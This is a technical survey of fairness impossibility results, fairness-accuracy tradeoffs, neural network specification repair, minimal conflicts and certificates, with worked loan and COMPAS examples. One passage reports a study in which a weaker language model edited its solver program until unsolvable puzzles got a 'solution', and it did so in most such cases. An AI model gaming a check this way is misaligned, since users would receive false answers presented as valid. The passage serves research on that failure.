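Suppose a bank's classifier approves or refuses loan applicants, some of whom would repay (Y = 1) and some of whom would default (Y = 0). A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who would repay. Four common rules require the following quantities to be the same in both groups:

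| Rule | Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share of applicants approved | P(approved) |
| Equal error rates | share of defaulters approved (false positive rate, FPR) and share of repayers refused (false negative rate, FNR) | P(approved given Y = 0) and P(refused given Y = 1) |
| Predictive parity | share of approved applicants who would repay (positive predictive value, PPV) | P(Y = 1 given approved) |
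| Calibration | share of applicants with score s who would repay, which must also equal s | P(Y = 1 given score s) = s |

Approving everyone satisfies the first two rules, but each group's PPV then equals its base rate, so predictive parity fails when the base rates differ. A classifier that refuses everyone has an undefined PPV, so software that skips undefined values would pass it on the first three rules.

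### The identity behind the conflict

In a group of N applicants, pN would repay, and the classifier approves (1 − FNR) · pN of them. It also approves FPR · (1 − p)N defaulters. PPV is the number of approved repayers divided by everyone approved, so the ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for FPR gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take 1,000 applicants per group, base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3:

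| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay, approved | 350 | 210 |
| All approved | 500 | 300 |
| Would default, approved | 150 of 500 | 90 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | about 0.13 |

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova found that both claims were true in data on 6,150 defendants. The base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so if PPV and FNR were equal across groups,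 the false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Equalizing the false positive rates would have required either missing a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones or giving up predictive parity.

Changing the cutoff for one group moves the imbalance elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50 and 30 percent. The last PPV below follows from the identity:

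| Group and cutoff | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.50 | 26.7% | 28.2% | 73.1% |
| B, 0.50 | 9.3% | 52.6% | 68.5% |
| B, 0.30 | 26.9% | 26.6% | about 54% |

When base rates differ, a yes/no classifier can satisfy both rules without predicting perfectly, though people often say it can't. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that the two rules are also compatible if the classifier never approves a defaulter, or never approves a repayer. A bank that approves 70 percent of the repayers in each group and no defaulters has an FPR of 0, an FNR of 0.3 and a PPV of 1 in both groups, although it wrongly refuses 30 percent of repayers.

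### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. It considers calibration within each group and two balance conditions, which require repayers to have the same average score in both groups and defaulters to as well. These three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

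The proof needs only averages. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y that of repayers, each the same in both groups. Then, for each group:

(1 − p)x + py = p

With p = 0.5, this gives x + y = 1. With p = 0.3, it gives 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. The only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and other solutions exist. One is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three fairness conditions but doesn't help the bank distinguish repayers from defaulters.

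Perfect prediction is possible only if the Bayes error is zero. Even when it isn't, a network can predict its training set perfectly by memorizing every label, as long as no two people in the set have identical features but different labels. Calibration and equal error rates then both hold on the training set, and the conflict between them appears only when the network makes predictions for new people.

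Adding demographic parity produces further conflicts. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, any two of the following rules leave almost nothing (equal error rates here means that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups):

| Rules required together | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates and calibration | only a perfect score |
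| Demographic parity and equal error rates | only scores unrelated to the outcome |
| Demographic parity and calibration | none |

For yes/no decisions, the second row follows from the formula for a group's approval rate, FPR + p · (1 − FNR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their approval rates can match only if 1 − FNR = FPR, which means the classifier approves defaulters as often as repayers.

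All these results assume that outcomes take only two values. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the conflict does not always arise for numerical outcomes. In their example, outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model's only input is whether a person's outcome is above 0.5, and it predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. One group makes up 10 percent of the lower half and 90 percent of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The predictions are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ, yet the predictions are calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction.

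### The error that demographic parity forces

A perfect classifier satisfies equal error rates, predictive parity and calibration, so none of these rules contradicts the labels by itself. Demographic parity contradicts the labels if base rates differ between groups.

Suppose the classifier approves a share s of each group. In a group with base rate p, it must make errors on at least |p − s| of the members, because the number of approvals differs from the number of repayers by that much. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the overall error is therefore at least:

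(|0.5 − s| + |0.3 − s|)/2 ≥ 0.1

Any s from 0.3 to 0.5 can reach this minimum of 10 percent. At 0.5, the bank makes no errors in group A and wrongly approves 20 percent of group B's members. At 0.3, it makes no errors in group B and wrongly refuses 20 percent of group A's members. At 0.4, it makes errors on 10 percent of each group. The overall error is the same in all three cases, so the bank cannot choose between these policies on accuracy alone.

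*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that, in general, demographic parity forces an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates on at least one of the two groups. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on the groups' joint error. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) points out that overall accuracy can hide the problem when the groups differ in size. If group B is a tenth of the applicants, the lowest overall error is 2 percent, but all of the errors fall on group B, where one decision in five is wrong.

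A looser rule requires fewer errors. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the most favored group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Approving 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B meets this standard and forces an error of 5 percent instead of 10.

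Requiring equal error rates as well as parity raises the minimum error in the example from 10 to 40 percent, according to a bound that Smola and Smola prove. The bank would have the same 40 percent error if it refused everyone. If approval rates may differ by 5 points, the minimum error is 7.5 percent with parity alone and 30 percent with parity and equal error rates.

### Whether the labels record the right outcome

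All these calculations use base rates from the labels. Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about where the labels come from, so their theorem holds whether the labels are accurate or biased.

Suppose that half of each group would repay, but the labels are loan officers' old judgments, and the officers wrongly rejected 40 percent of the good applicants in group B. The labels then have base rates of 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B. A classifier that correctly identifies everyone who would repay satisfies demographic parity but disagrees with 10 percent of the labels, and this forced "error" comes entirely from the officers' mistakes.

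Researchers who take the labels as given think parity is the rule to give up. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, consider parity inappropriate in criminal justice because base rates differ between groups, and Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending. A practical argument for calibration to the recorded outcome is that judges have an incentive to take a defendant's group into account if the same score means a different risk in each group.

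The opposing view is that a classifier should not reproduce a bias just because the labels contain it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives the example of police who are more likely to unfairly decide that members of minorities have violated parole. If those decisions are the labels, a classifier can satisfy calibration or equal error rates and still preserve the bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed between 20 and 100 percent of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training, which harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data did. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) models how the bias arose and aims for accuracy on the unbiased labels, which are usually unobserved.

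This second view is right about what the classifier should predict, but it needs evidence of the bias from outside the dataset. The same labels could come from biased officers or from groups that really do repay at different rates. Demographic parity doesn't supply this evidence, and it limits only how many people the bank approves, not which ones. Among 1,000 members of group B, the bank could approve the 300 with good labels and 200 others at random. This policy makes 200 errors against the labels, as many as the classifier that identifies every repayer, but only about 57 of the 200 people chosen at random would repay.

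Resampling to equalize base rates has a similar weakness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data this way. Their results looked fair on the usual measures but showed a disparity of about 10 percent on data from an audit study. Correcting individual labels, as with monotonicity, requires knowing which ones are wrong.

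Base rates can also change in response to the classifier. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule according to how it treats them. If the designer can also vary the stakes, equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold. By Chouldechova's identity, this requires the base rates to become equal, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives.

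### How far approximate versions can hold together

Few engineers need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that nearly satisfying their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Smola and Smola give a simpler limit for calibrated scores. Let the false positive rate be the average score of defaulters, and the false negative rate be 1 minus the average score of repayers. If each of these rates may differ between the groups by at most t, then in each group:

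FPR + FNR ≤ t / (difference in base rates)

With a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate difference of 20 points, the two error rates can add up to at most 0.25. They add up to 1 for a score that gives all members of a group their base rate, so only a very accurate score can meet the limit. With a difference of 10 points, the limit is 0.5. With a difference of 5 points or less, even the base-rate score meets it.

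Pleiss and colleagues kept calibration exact and equalized only one error rate. Their method makes predictions worse for the group with the lower error rate by replacing some randomly chosen members' scores with the group's base rate. Suppose calibrated scores give group A an FPR and FNR of 0.25 each, and group B an FPR of 0.12 and an FNR of 0.28. To raise group B's FPR to 0.25, the bank has to replace the scores of 72 percent of its members, which raises the group's FNR to 0.58. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated solution has lower error, assuming that nobody can improve the original classifiers. If group A's FPR were above 0.3, there would be no solution, because even giving every member of group B the base rate would raise the group's FPR only to 0.3.

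They tried this on three datasets:

- On Adult, which contains census data on income, they equalized false negative rates for men and women, but the difference in false positive rates grew.
- On Heart, with medical data on 906 adults, a weighted sum of the two error rates was already almost equal for middle-aged adults and seniors. Little had to change, but the separate error rates still differed.
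- On COMPAS, equal false positive rates were impossible, because they would have required a classifier worse than a constant score for white defendants.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) applies calibration to the score and equal error rates to the final decisions based on it. This avoids Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, but if base rates differ between groups, the positive predictive value (PPV) of the decisions generally must differ too.

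Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are much more optimistic. They allowed small differences in FPR, FNR and PPV and examined 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute in five collections of real data. For each, a solver looked for a group of people to select that met all three tolerances, with 30 percent of the selected people being false positives. It failed for every selection size in only three of the 32 combinations. Here are some of the results:

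| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Selection sizes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the US, women and men | 44.3% and 48.7% | all |
| Mathematics exam in Ukraine, rural and urban students | 39.9% and 28.1% | 5–90% of people |
| Travel time in the US, four racial groups | 48.5% to 69.2% | 5–55% |
| Diabetes risk in Bangladesh, women and men | 90.1% and 44.8% | 5–10% |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban students | 27.0% and 8.6% | none |

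Bell and colleagues conclude that a tolerance of 5 points is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. This is partly because they measure tolerance in absolute points. If a classifier selects few people, both groups have low false positive rates and high false negative rates, so the differences between groups tend to be small. In the diabetes data, a classifier that selects 5 percent of people, 30 percent of them false positives, misses about 94 percent of those at risk.

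The loan example shows the same effect. Suppose PPV and FNR may each differ between the groups by up to 5 points, in whichever direction brings the false positive rates closer. A classifier with a PPV of about 0.7 and an FNR of about 0.3 still has false positive rates of 25.6 and 15.0 percent, which are too far apart. A classifier that misses about two-thirds of repayers, with FNRs of 0.70 and 0.65, has false positive rates of 11.4 and 7.2 percent, so all three differences are within 5 points.

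The solver also had access to every label when making its selections. Its solutions prove only that the approximate rules don't contradict each other for those people. Bell and colleagues leave open whether anyone can train a classifier to make such selections for new applicants.

Combining demographic parity with equal error rates leaves less room. Smola and Smola prove that the difference between a classifier's true positive rate (1 − FNR) and its FPR is at most the total unfairness divided by the difference in base rates. Total unfairness here means the difference in approval rates plus the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The last column applies their bound to a total of 5 points:

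| Dataset | Groups | Difference in base rates | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | men and women | 19.9 points | 0.25 |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 13.2 points | 0.38 |
| Income in California | white and non-white people | 8.6 points | 0.58 |

Requiring equal error rates without parity worsened predictions less. In all 30 tests (ten random splits of each dataset), making error rates exactly equal worsened predictions, by the same score, only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

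Elzayn and Goldin explain why fairness methods often just exchange one violation for another. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they prove that a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and differences in average scores equals:

mean squared error × (group A's share of repayers − group A's share of defaulters)

In the loan example, group A makes up 62.5 percent of repayers and 41.7 percent of defaulters, so a score with a mean squared error of 0.15 has a total violation of about 0.031. Cutting the error to 0.10 lowers the total to about 0.021. On COMPAS, Adult and two banking datasets, methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which increased the total. A small total doesn't prove that a score is fair, because violations in opposite directions cancel out.

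### Why a check needs a stated population

One input is enough to show that a classifier violates a robustness rule, and two are enough for a monotonicity rule. One or two applicants cannot show that it violates demographic parity, which requires the classifier to approve the same share of each group. For example, a classifier that approves everyone with an income above 40,000 satisfies parity in a city where half of each group earns more than that, but violates it in a city where half of group A and only a third of group B do.

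The specification must therefore state how common each kind of applicant is in each group. For equal error rates, predictive parity and calibration, it must also state how often each kind of applicant repays. If the population is a fixed list of labeled people, an engineer can check all four rules by counting. For a wider population, the engineer can only estimate from a sample. With 1,000 people sampled from each group and rates near 50 percent, the estimated difference in approval rates between groups has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4.4 points, almost as large as the 5-point tolerance that Bell and colleagues discuss.

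## Finding the conflict and proving that it is one

The first sign of a contradictory specification is usually a counterexample-guided repair that doesn't finish because every round finds another violation. Most tools eventually stop without succeeding. SpecRepair, by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, stops after a fixed number of rounds. The tool in *Fossil 2.0* (2023), which trains small networks to serve as proofs about dynamical systems, runs a similar loop until a verifier finds no counterexample or time runs out. Reaching such a limit doesn't by itself show that the specification is impossible to satisfy, as the first section explained.

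### When the repair loop is sure to end

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for linear models if each rule puts a linear limit on the output over a bounded input set with flat sides, and the verifier always returns the worst violation. A linear model's worst violation lies at one of the input set's finitely many corners. Once the loop adds a constraint for a corner, the model can't break the rule there again, so each new violation must be at a different corner. A similar argument covers a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron if the input sets are boxes. If no such model satisfies the rules, the loop still ends, because it reaches a finite list of constraints that no parameters meet.

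The loop can run forever if the verifier doesn't always return the worst violation. Suppose a model with one parameter θ outputs θ − x, and a rule requires an output of at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. Setting θ = 1 satisfies the rule. The loop starts at θ = 0 and always picks the smallest θ that fits the counterexamples so far. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, one correction is enough. But it might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Then θ takes the same values, so it stays below 1/2 and never reaches 1.

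An unbounded input set can have the same effect, even with the worst violations. In a second example from Boetius and colleagues, θ must satisfy

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x.

θ = −1 is a solution, because the second term is then 1. But the performance measure penalizes negative values of θ, so the loop starts at 0. The counterexample x = 0 pushes θ to 1, the counterexample x = 1 pushes it to 2, and the loop moves away from the solution forever.

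Boetius and colleagues left open whether the loop always ends for deep networks with bounded input sets, which is the usual case in practice. On a real computer, it must end if the retraining step always finds suitable parameters when they exist. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so an architecture has only finitely many possible networks, and each counterexample permanently rules out the current one. But an ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, so with 32 bits for each, the limit is about 2 to the power of 425,760 rounds.

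In their experiments, with a verifier that searched for the worst violation, repair succeeded for 82.5 percent of the ACAS Xu networks and 96 percent of the MNIST specifications. The rest failed because the verifier timed out, not because of the number of rounds. With a faster verifier that stopped at the first violation, all of them succeeded, even though this kind of verifier can make the loop run forever. The specifications were the same both times, so none of those failures came from a contradiction. On some other tasks, retraining failed with the counterexamples from one search method and succeeded with those from another.

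### Infeasible for one model or for every function

For some models, a solver can do the retraining step exactly and prove that no parameters fit the counterexamples. The proof covers only the kind of model that the solver searched. In the database-index experiment from the first section, a valid line existed for 72 percent of the models when predictions could be off by 100 positions, and for 97 percent when they could be off by 150. But looking up the nearest entry satisfies the rules even at 100 positions, so using a model that isn't limited to a straight line would also have helped, as loosening the error bound did.

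*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a repair tool for deep networks that reports when a repair is infeasible. Exact repair is hard because changing a weight in a ReLU network affects both which units are active and what the active units compute. The tool keeps a frozen copy of the network to decide which units are active and changes weights only in a second copy, so the output depends linearly on the weights of any one layer. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the rules at a list of inputs, or prove that no change to that layer satisfies them.

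The proof covers only changes to that layer. In the running example, changing one first-layer weight by Δ gives an output of −0.5 − 0.5Δ at x = 0.5 and −1 − Δ at x = 1, so the output at 1 is always twice the output at 0.5. If a rule requires both outputs to lie between −0.5 and −0.4, the linear program has no solution, although a function that always outputs −0.45 satisfies the rule.

Adding units to the network gives a repair tool more freedom. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, add a small patch network for each faulty region where the original network computes a single linear function. In one example, the output must lie between 0 and 2, but the network outputs 2.6 at the input (0.9, 0.9). The patch subtracts half the sum of the two inputs throughout the region, which lowers this output to 1.7. Its effect fades quickly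 outside the region.

Fu and Li's guarantee that a patch exists for every faulty input assumes that the rule allows at least one output. A patch can turn the function in its region into any linear function, including a constant one. So if a rule covers the whole region and no patch satisfies it, the rule allows no output at all. This happens if an engineer combines two rules that share no allowed output.

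### Leaving the network out

The most direct test for a contradiction uses a solver and no network. The engineer picks some inputs, treats the outputs there as unknowns, writes down every rule and label that applies, and runs the solver to look for values that satisfy them all. If there are none, no function satisfies the specification, because the outputs of any such function at those inputs would be a solution.

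*MUC-G4* (2025), a method for verifying compressed networks, relies on the same reasoning. It replaces some ReLU constraints with looser linear ones, and any constraints that contradict each other after the loosening also did before it. Leaving out the network loosens the constraints as far as possible, so any contradiction that remains applies to every network.

Suppose a function has one input and one numerical output, with three rules and a label:

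- R1: the output is at least 2 for inputs from 0 to 5.
- R2: the output is at most 1 for inputs from 4 to 8.
- R3: the output is at most 4 everywhere.
- Label: the output at 4.5 is 3, give or take 0.5.

| Inputs | Test input | What applies | Allowed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | −1 | R3 | at most 4 |
| from 0 to just below 4 | 2 | R1, R3 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 to 5, except 4.5 | 4.2 | R1, R2, R3 | none |
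| 4.5 | 4.5 | R1, R2, R3, label | none |
| from just above 5 to 8 | 6 | R2, R3 | at most 1 |
| above 8 | 9 | R3 | at most 4 |

Six test inputs are enough to check the whole number line here. The requirements that apply change only at 0, 4, 4.5, 5 and 8, so the result at a test input holds for every input in its row. In general, a finite check of pointwise rules is complete if it tests at least one input for every combination of rules and labels that can apply together. Randomly chosen inputs would almost certainly miss a label at exactly 4.5.

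With n rules on a single input, there are at most 2n limits and therefore at most 4n + 1 cases to test. With several input coordinates, the cases multiply. For ACAS Xu, with five coordinates and ten rules, a computer can simply go through the combinations of rules. With hundreds of coordinates, the problem is NP-hard even if every input set is a box. Consider a logic formula with m clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and build the following specification:

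1. Use one input coordinate for each variable, where a value above 0.5 means true and a value below 0.5 means false. Use scores y0 to ym as outputs.
2. For each part of clause j, such as "not b", add a rule that requires y(j−1) < yj wherever that part is true.
3. Add a rule that requires ym < y0 everywhere.

The comparisons form a ring, and so contradict each other, exactly at the inputs that make every clause true. A fast method for finding contradictions in all such specifications would therefore also solve every logic formula of this kind.

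Problems that involve the network are also hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes checking whether a ReLU network's outputs stay within given limits as co-NP-complete, so finding a violation is NP-hard. Repair requires finding parameters that work for all inputs. If the parameters come from a finite grid, Wurm places repair one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly difficult problem classes, and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems at that level. For real-valued parameters, Wurm proves a higher upper bound on the difficulty.

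Relational rules link the unknown outputs at different inputs. If monotonicity or a Lipschitz condition is the only rule for a single numerical output, checking the labeled examples is enough, because the formulas of Takhanov and McShane extend any consistent labels to all other inputs. When both rules apply, the check may also need to include unlabeled inputs. In the credit-score example, the labels of P and Q conflicted only because of what the rules required for R, an unlabeled applicant.

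Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a suitable network exists. The steering rule that forbids all commands between −0.5 and 0.5 passes at every input, but no continuous function satisfies both the rule and its two labels.

### Minimal conflicts

If the solver reports only that the four requirements are contradictory, the engineer still doesn't know which ones clash. A minimal conflict is more useful, because every member of it is necessary for the contradiction. The example has two:

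- R1 and R2 clash at every input from 4 to 5.
- R2 and the label clash at 4.5, where R2 allows at most 1 and the label requires at least 2.5.

R3 belongs to neither. Logicians call such a set a minimal unsatisfiable subset, and for linear constraints the usual name is irreducible infeasible subsystem. The simplest way to find one is the deletion algorithm, which removes each requirement in turn and tests whether the remaining ones are still contradictory. If they are, the requirement stays out. Otherwise, the algorithm puts it back.

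| Requirement to test | Remaining requirements | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R2, R3, label | contradictory | drop R1 |
| R2 | R3, label | satisfiable | keep R2 |
| R3 | R2, label | contradictory | drop R3 |
| Label | R2 | satisfiable | keep the label |

The algorithm returns the conflict between R2 and the label. This conflict is minimal because the algorithm kept each member only when the others were satisfiable without it, and later deletions cannot make a satisfiable set contradictory. If the algorithm had tested the label first, it would have dropped the label and returned R1 and R2. It uses one solver call per requirement and finds one minimal conflict, which need not be the smallest. An engineer who sees only the conflict between R2 and the label might delete the label, but the specification would still be contradictory because R1 and R2 conflict.

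*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether minimal conflicts help language models correct their own specifications. The models translated puzzles such as seating plans and work schedules into logic programs for a solver. When a program had no solution, the deletion algorithm found a minimal conflict among the model's constraints. The model then received the conflict and a request to correct the program or confirm that the problem was unsolvable. In one case, the conflict consisted of the staffing requirement for the last day of a schedule and the individual workload limits of six workers. The model identified that it had made the staffing requirement stricter than the original text, relaxed it, and got a valid schedule.

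Of the 77 problems, 14 really were unsolvable. With only a generic error message, the weaker of two models kept changing its program until it had a "solution" in 79 percent of these cases, compared with 7 percent when it was given the minimal conflict. The stronger model never did this with either kind of feedback. The weaker model's improvement may not come entirely from the minimal conflict, because the generic message also left out the explicit option of calling the problem unsolvable. People who edit a specification until the solver accepts it also risk making an impossible problem solvable by dropping a requirement they needed.

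*LTLGuard* (2026) applies a similar check to rules about events over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A language model translates the rules into temporal logic, and a solver returns either a sequence of events that satisfies all of them or a contradictory subset. This subset may still contain rules that aren't needed for the contradiction, which the deletion algorithm could remove.

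### Certificates that anyone can check

Solvers can have bugs and rounding errors, so it helps to have a proof of the contradiction that doesn't rely on the solver. For linear constraints, there is always a simple one. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply them by non-negative numbers, which serve as the certificate, and add them up to get a false statement such as 0 ≤ −1.

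At the input 4.5, R1 requires −y ≤ −2 and R2 requires y ≤ 1. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. The label consists of two inequalities, y ≥ 2.5 and y ≤ 3.5. The certificate is more precise than the minimal conflict because it shows that only y ≥ 2.5 conflicts with R2.

The multipliers are not always 1. Take three rules for two outputs: y1 ≥ 3·y0, y1 ≤ 4 and y0 ≥ 2. Any two are compatible. Multiplying the last rule by 3 gives 3·y0 ≥ 6, and adding all three gives 0 ≤ −2. (The cycles in order graphs and the negative cycles in difference graphs are certificates in which every multiplier is 1.)

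A certificate also speeds up the search for a minimal conflict. Inequalities with a multiplier of zero aren't needed for the proof, so the deletion algorithm needs to test only the rest. If a specification has thousands of rules and the certificate uses 12 of them, 12 solver calls are enough.

If a rule contains "or", the proof needs a certificate for every combination of alternatives. ReLU units have the same effect when the network is part of the problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verification problem as a set of linear constraints plus one constraint for each ReLU unit. Each unit is either active or inactive, and a proof may have to cover both cases for many units, so it can become very long. The test with free outputs has no ReLU units, so its proof only has to cover the combinations of alternatives in the rules.

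Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic also removes the effect of numerical tolerances. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a version of the counterexample loop that stops once the worst violation is within a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and two rules require y ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1.99. An output of 1.995 breaks each rule by only 0.005, so the loop accepts it, although the rules contradict each other. The 0.01 safety margin in the database-index experiment can have the opposite effect, making the solver reject a line that satisfies the rules exactly.

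### Minimal corrections

A minimal correction is a set of requirements whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, with none removed needlessly. The example has two minimal corrections: R2 alone, or R1 and the label together. Removing only R1 or only the label isn't enough, because R2 still conflicts with whichever one remains.

A correction must contain at least one member of every minimal conflict, since any conflict it misses would remain. Conversely, if a set contains a member of every minimal conflict, removing it leaves the rest satisfiable. The minimal corrections are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, meaning the sets that include something from each conflict and nothing unnecessary. Likewise, the minimal conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the corrections. The two corrections in the example therefore imply that every minimal conflict contains R2 and either R1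 or the label.

This link gives a method for finding the smallest correction without listing every conflict:

1. Find one minimal conflict, here R2 and the label.
2. Choose a smallest set that hits all the conflicts found so far, say the label alone.
3. Remove it and test the rest. R1, R2 and R3 are still contradictory, and the deletion algorithm finds the conflict between R1 and R2.
4. Choose again. R2 is the only single requirement that hits both conflicts, and removing it leaves a satisfiable specification.

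When the method stops, its correction is a smallest one, because any correction must include at least one member of every conflict found, and the method chose a smallest set that does. But finding a smallest correction is NP-hard in general. If every minimal conflict has two members, as with overlapping robustness balls, a smallest correction is a minimum vertex cover of the conflict graph. This problem is easy when the graph is bipartite, but arbitrary rules can produce any graph.

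Listing all the conflicts can be impractical even when there are few corrections. Suppose ten comparisons between scores form a ring, and two departments each write down all ten, making 20 rules. A minimal conflict contains one copy of each comparison, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal conflicts. But there are only ten minimal corrections, each removing both copies of one comparison.

Group fairness rules produce conflicts of a very different size. In the loan example from the previous section, each group had 1,000 applicants, with 500 repayers in group A and 300 in group B. Suppose the approvals are the unknowns, the labels fix all of them, and demographic parity requires equal numbers of approvals in the two groups. Parity fails once the labels fix more approvals in group A than group B can still match, which takes at least 1,001 labels that are either approvals in A or refusals in B.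 There are 1,200 such labels, so every minimal conflict consists of the parity rule and 1,001 of them. The smallest correction is to drop the parity rule. If the bank wants to keep parity, it has to give up 200 labels, which is the 10 percent error calculated earlier. The deletion algorithm would return one of the many possible sets of 1,001 labels, determined only by the order in which it tests them.

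## Relaxing the specification or correcting the data

To resolve a conflict, an engineer rarely has to delete a whole rule. In the previous section's example, R1 required an output of at least 2 for inputs from 0 to 5, R2 required at most 1 for inputs from 4 to 8, R3 required at most 4 everywhere, and a label gave the output at 4.5 as 3, give or take 0.5. Deleting R2 resolves both conflicts. It also removes the limit between 5 and 8, where nothing conflicts with it. Smaller changes are possible:

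| Remedy | In the example | What still holds | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the label | change 3 to 1 at 4.5 | all three rules as written, so R1 and R2 still clash | people who rely on the old label, if it was right |
| Narrow a rule | start R2 at 5.5 | R1, R3 and the label; R2 from 5.5 to 8 | people whom R2 protected from 4 to 5.5 |
| Weaken a rule | raise R2's limit to 2.5 | every rule on all its inputs, with a looser R2 | people whom outputs between 1 and 2.5 can harm |
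| Abstain | give no output from 4 to 5 | every rule wherever there is an output | whoever has to decide instead |
| Rank the rules | let R2 yield to R1 and the label | R1, R3 and the label; R2 wherever it doesn't clash with them | people who rely on R2 |

(R2 starts at 5.5 rather than just above 5 so that a continuous network has room to come down from 2 to 1.)

Several methods from earlier sections fit into this table. Minimal relabeling and adversarial pruning change the data, confidence thresholds narrow a rule, approximate group fairness weakens one, and self-correcting networks abstain. The choice depends mainly on which requirement is wrong. If a label is wrong, the engineer should correct it, because loosening a rule to fit it would build the mistake into the specification. If every requirement is reasonable by itself but they can't all be met, someone has to accept less than they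 wanted.

### A separate radius for each example

With one radius for all examples, a single close pair limits the whole dataset. An engineer can instead give each example i its own radius r_i. If d_ij is the distance between examples i and j, and R is a cap, a linear program finds the largest total:

maximize Σ r_i, subject to r_i + r_j < d_ij for every differently labeled pair, and 0 ≤ r_i ≤ R

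Solvers need "≤" instead of "<", so in practice the engineer subtracts a small margin from each distance, say 0.1.

If examples labeled A, B and A are at 0, 3 and 10 and each radius is capped at 2, the last example can have a radius of 2 because it is 7 away from B. The first two radii can add up to at most 2.9, so the maximum total is 4.9. Radii of 2 and 0.9, 0.9 and 2, or 1.45 each all reach that maximum. A uniform radius could be at most 1.45, for a total of 4.35.

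The total radius is a poor objective when one example conflicts with several others. If the last example moves to 6 and the cap rises to 3, each unit of radius for B takes a unit from both A's, so the program gives each A a radius of 2.9 and B a radius of 0. B keeps its label but loses all its protection, even though it needs protection more than the A's do if A means "empty road" and B means "pedestrian".

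In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found the same bias in average certified radius, which researchers use to compare classifiers. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it. The winning class's share of the votes determines the certified radius, within which the prediction is robust with high probability. Raising that share from 99 to 99.9 percent adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 76 percent, so easy images dominate the average. With two equally common classes and enough noisy copies, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a larger average radius than one for which the right class gets 90 percent of the votes on every image. Sun and colleagues set a new record for the average radius on CIFAR-10 with a method that discards hard images during training.

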